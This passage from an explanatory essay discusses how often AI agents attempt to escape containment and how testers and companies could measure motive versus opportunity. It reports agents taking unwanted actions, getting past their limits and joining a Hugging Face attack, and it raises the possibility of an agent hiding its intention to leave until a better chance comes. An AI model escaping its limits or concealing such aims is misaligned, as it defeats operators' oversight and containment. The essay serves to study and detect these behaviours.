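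The best-supported claim is that escape attempts are rare, at least in ordinary use. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs it monitored, all apparently aimed at completing the user's task. But rare actions can cluster, as when hundreds of agents joined the Hugging Face attack within days.

A narrower argument still holds. Current models show little sign of seeking freedom for its own sake and rarely try to hide from people, which helps with containment. Operators can make escape attempts less likely by giving agents solvable tasks and a safe way to stop, and they have a good chance of noticing an attempt if they are watching. But they still can't rely on weak safeguards for hard tasks.

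Testers could distinguish a lack of motive from a lack of opportunity by giving agents an escape route when their task is easy or already finished. An agent that escapes only to finish its work should ignore the route, while one that has freedom as a goal should take it. Testers could also offer one that lets the agent keep running but doesn't help with its task.

Companies could count agents' attempts to get past their limits in real use, both blocked and successful, and report them by task difficulty. If attempts stayed rare as agents gained skill and access, that would suggest a lack of motive. If attempts were common but kept failing, only the safeguards would be holding the agents back. Neither count would reveal an agent that wanted to leave but was waiting for a better chance. To find one, researchers would need tests it couldn't distinguish from real work, or a reliable way to read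 its intentions from its internal workings.
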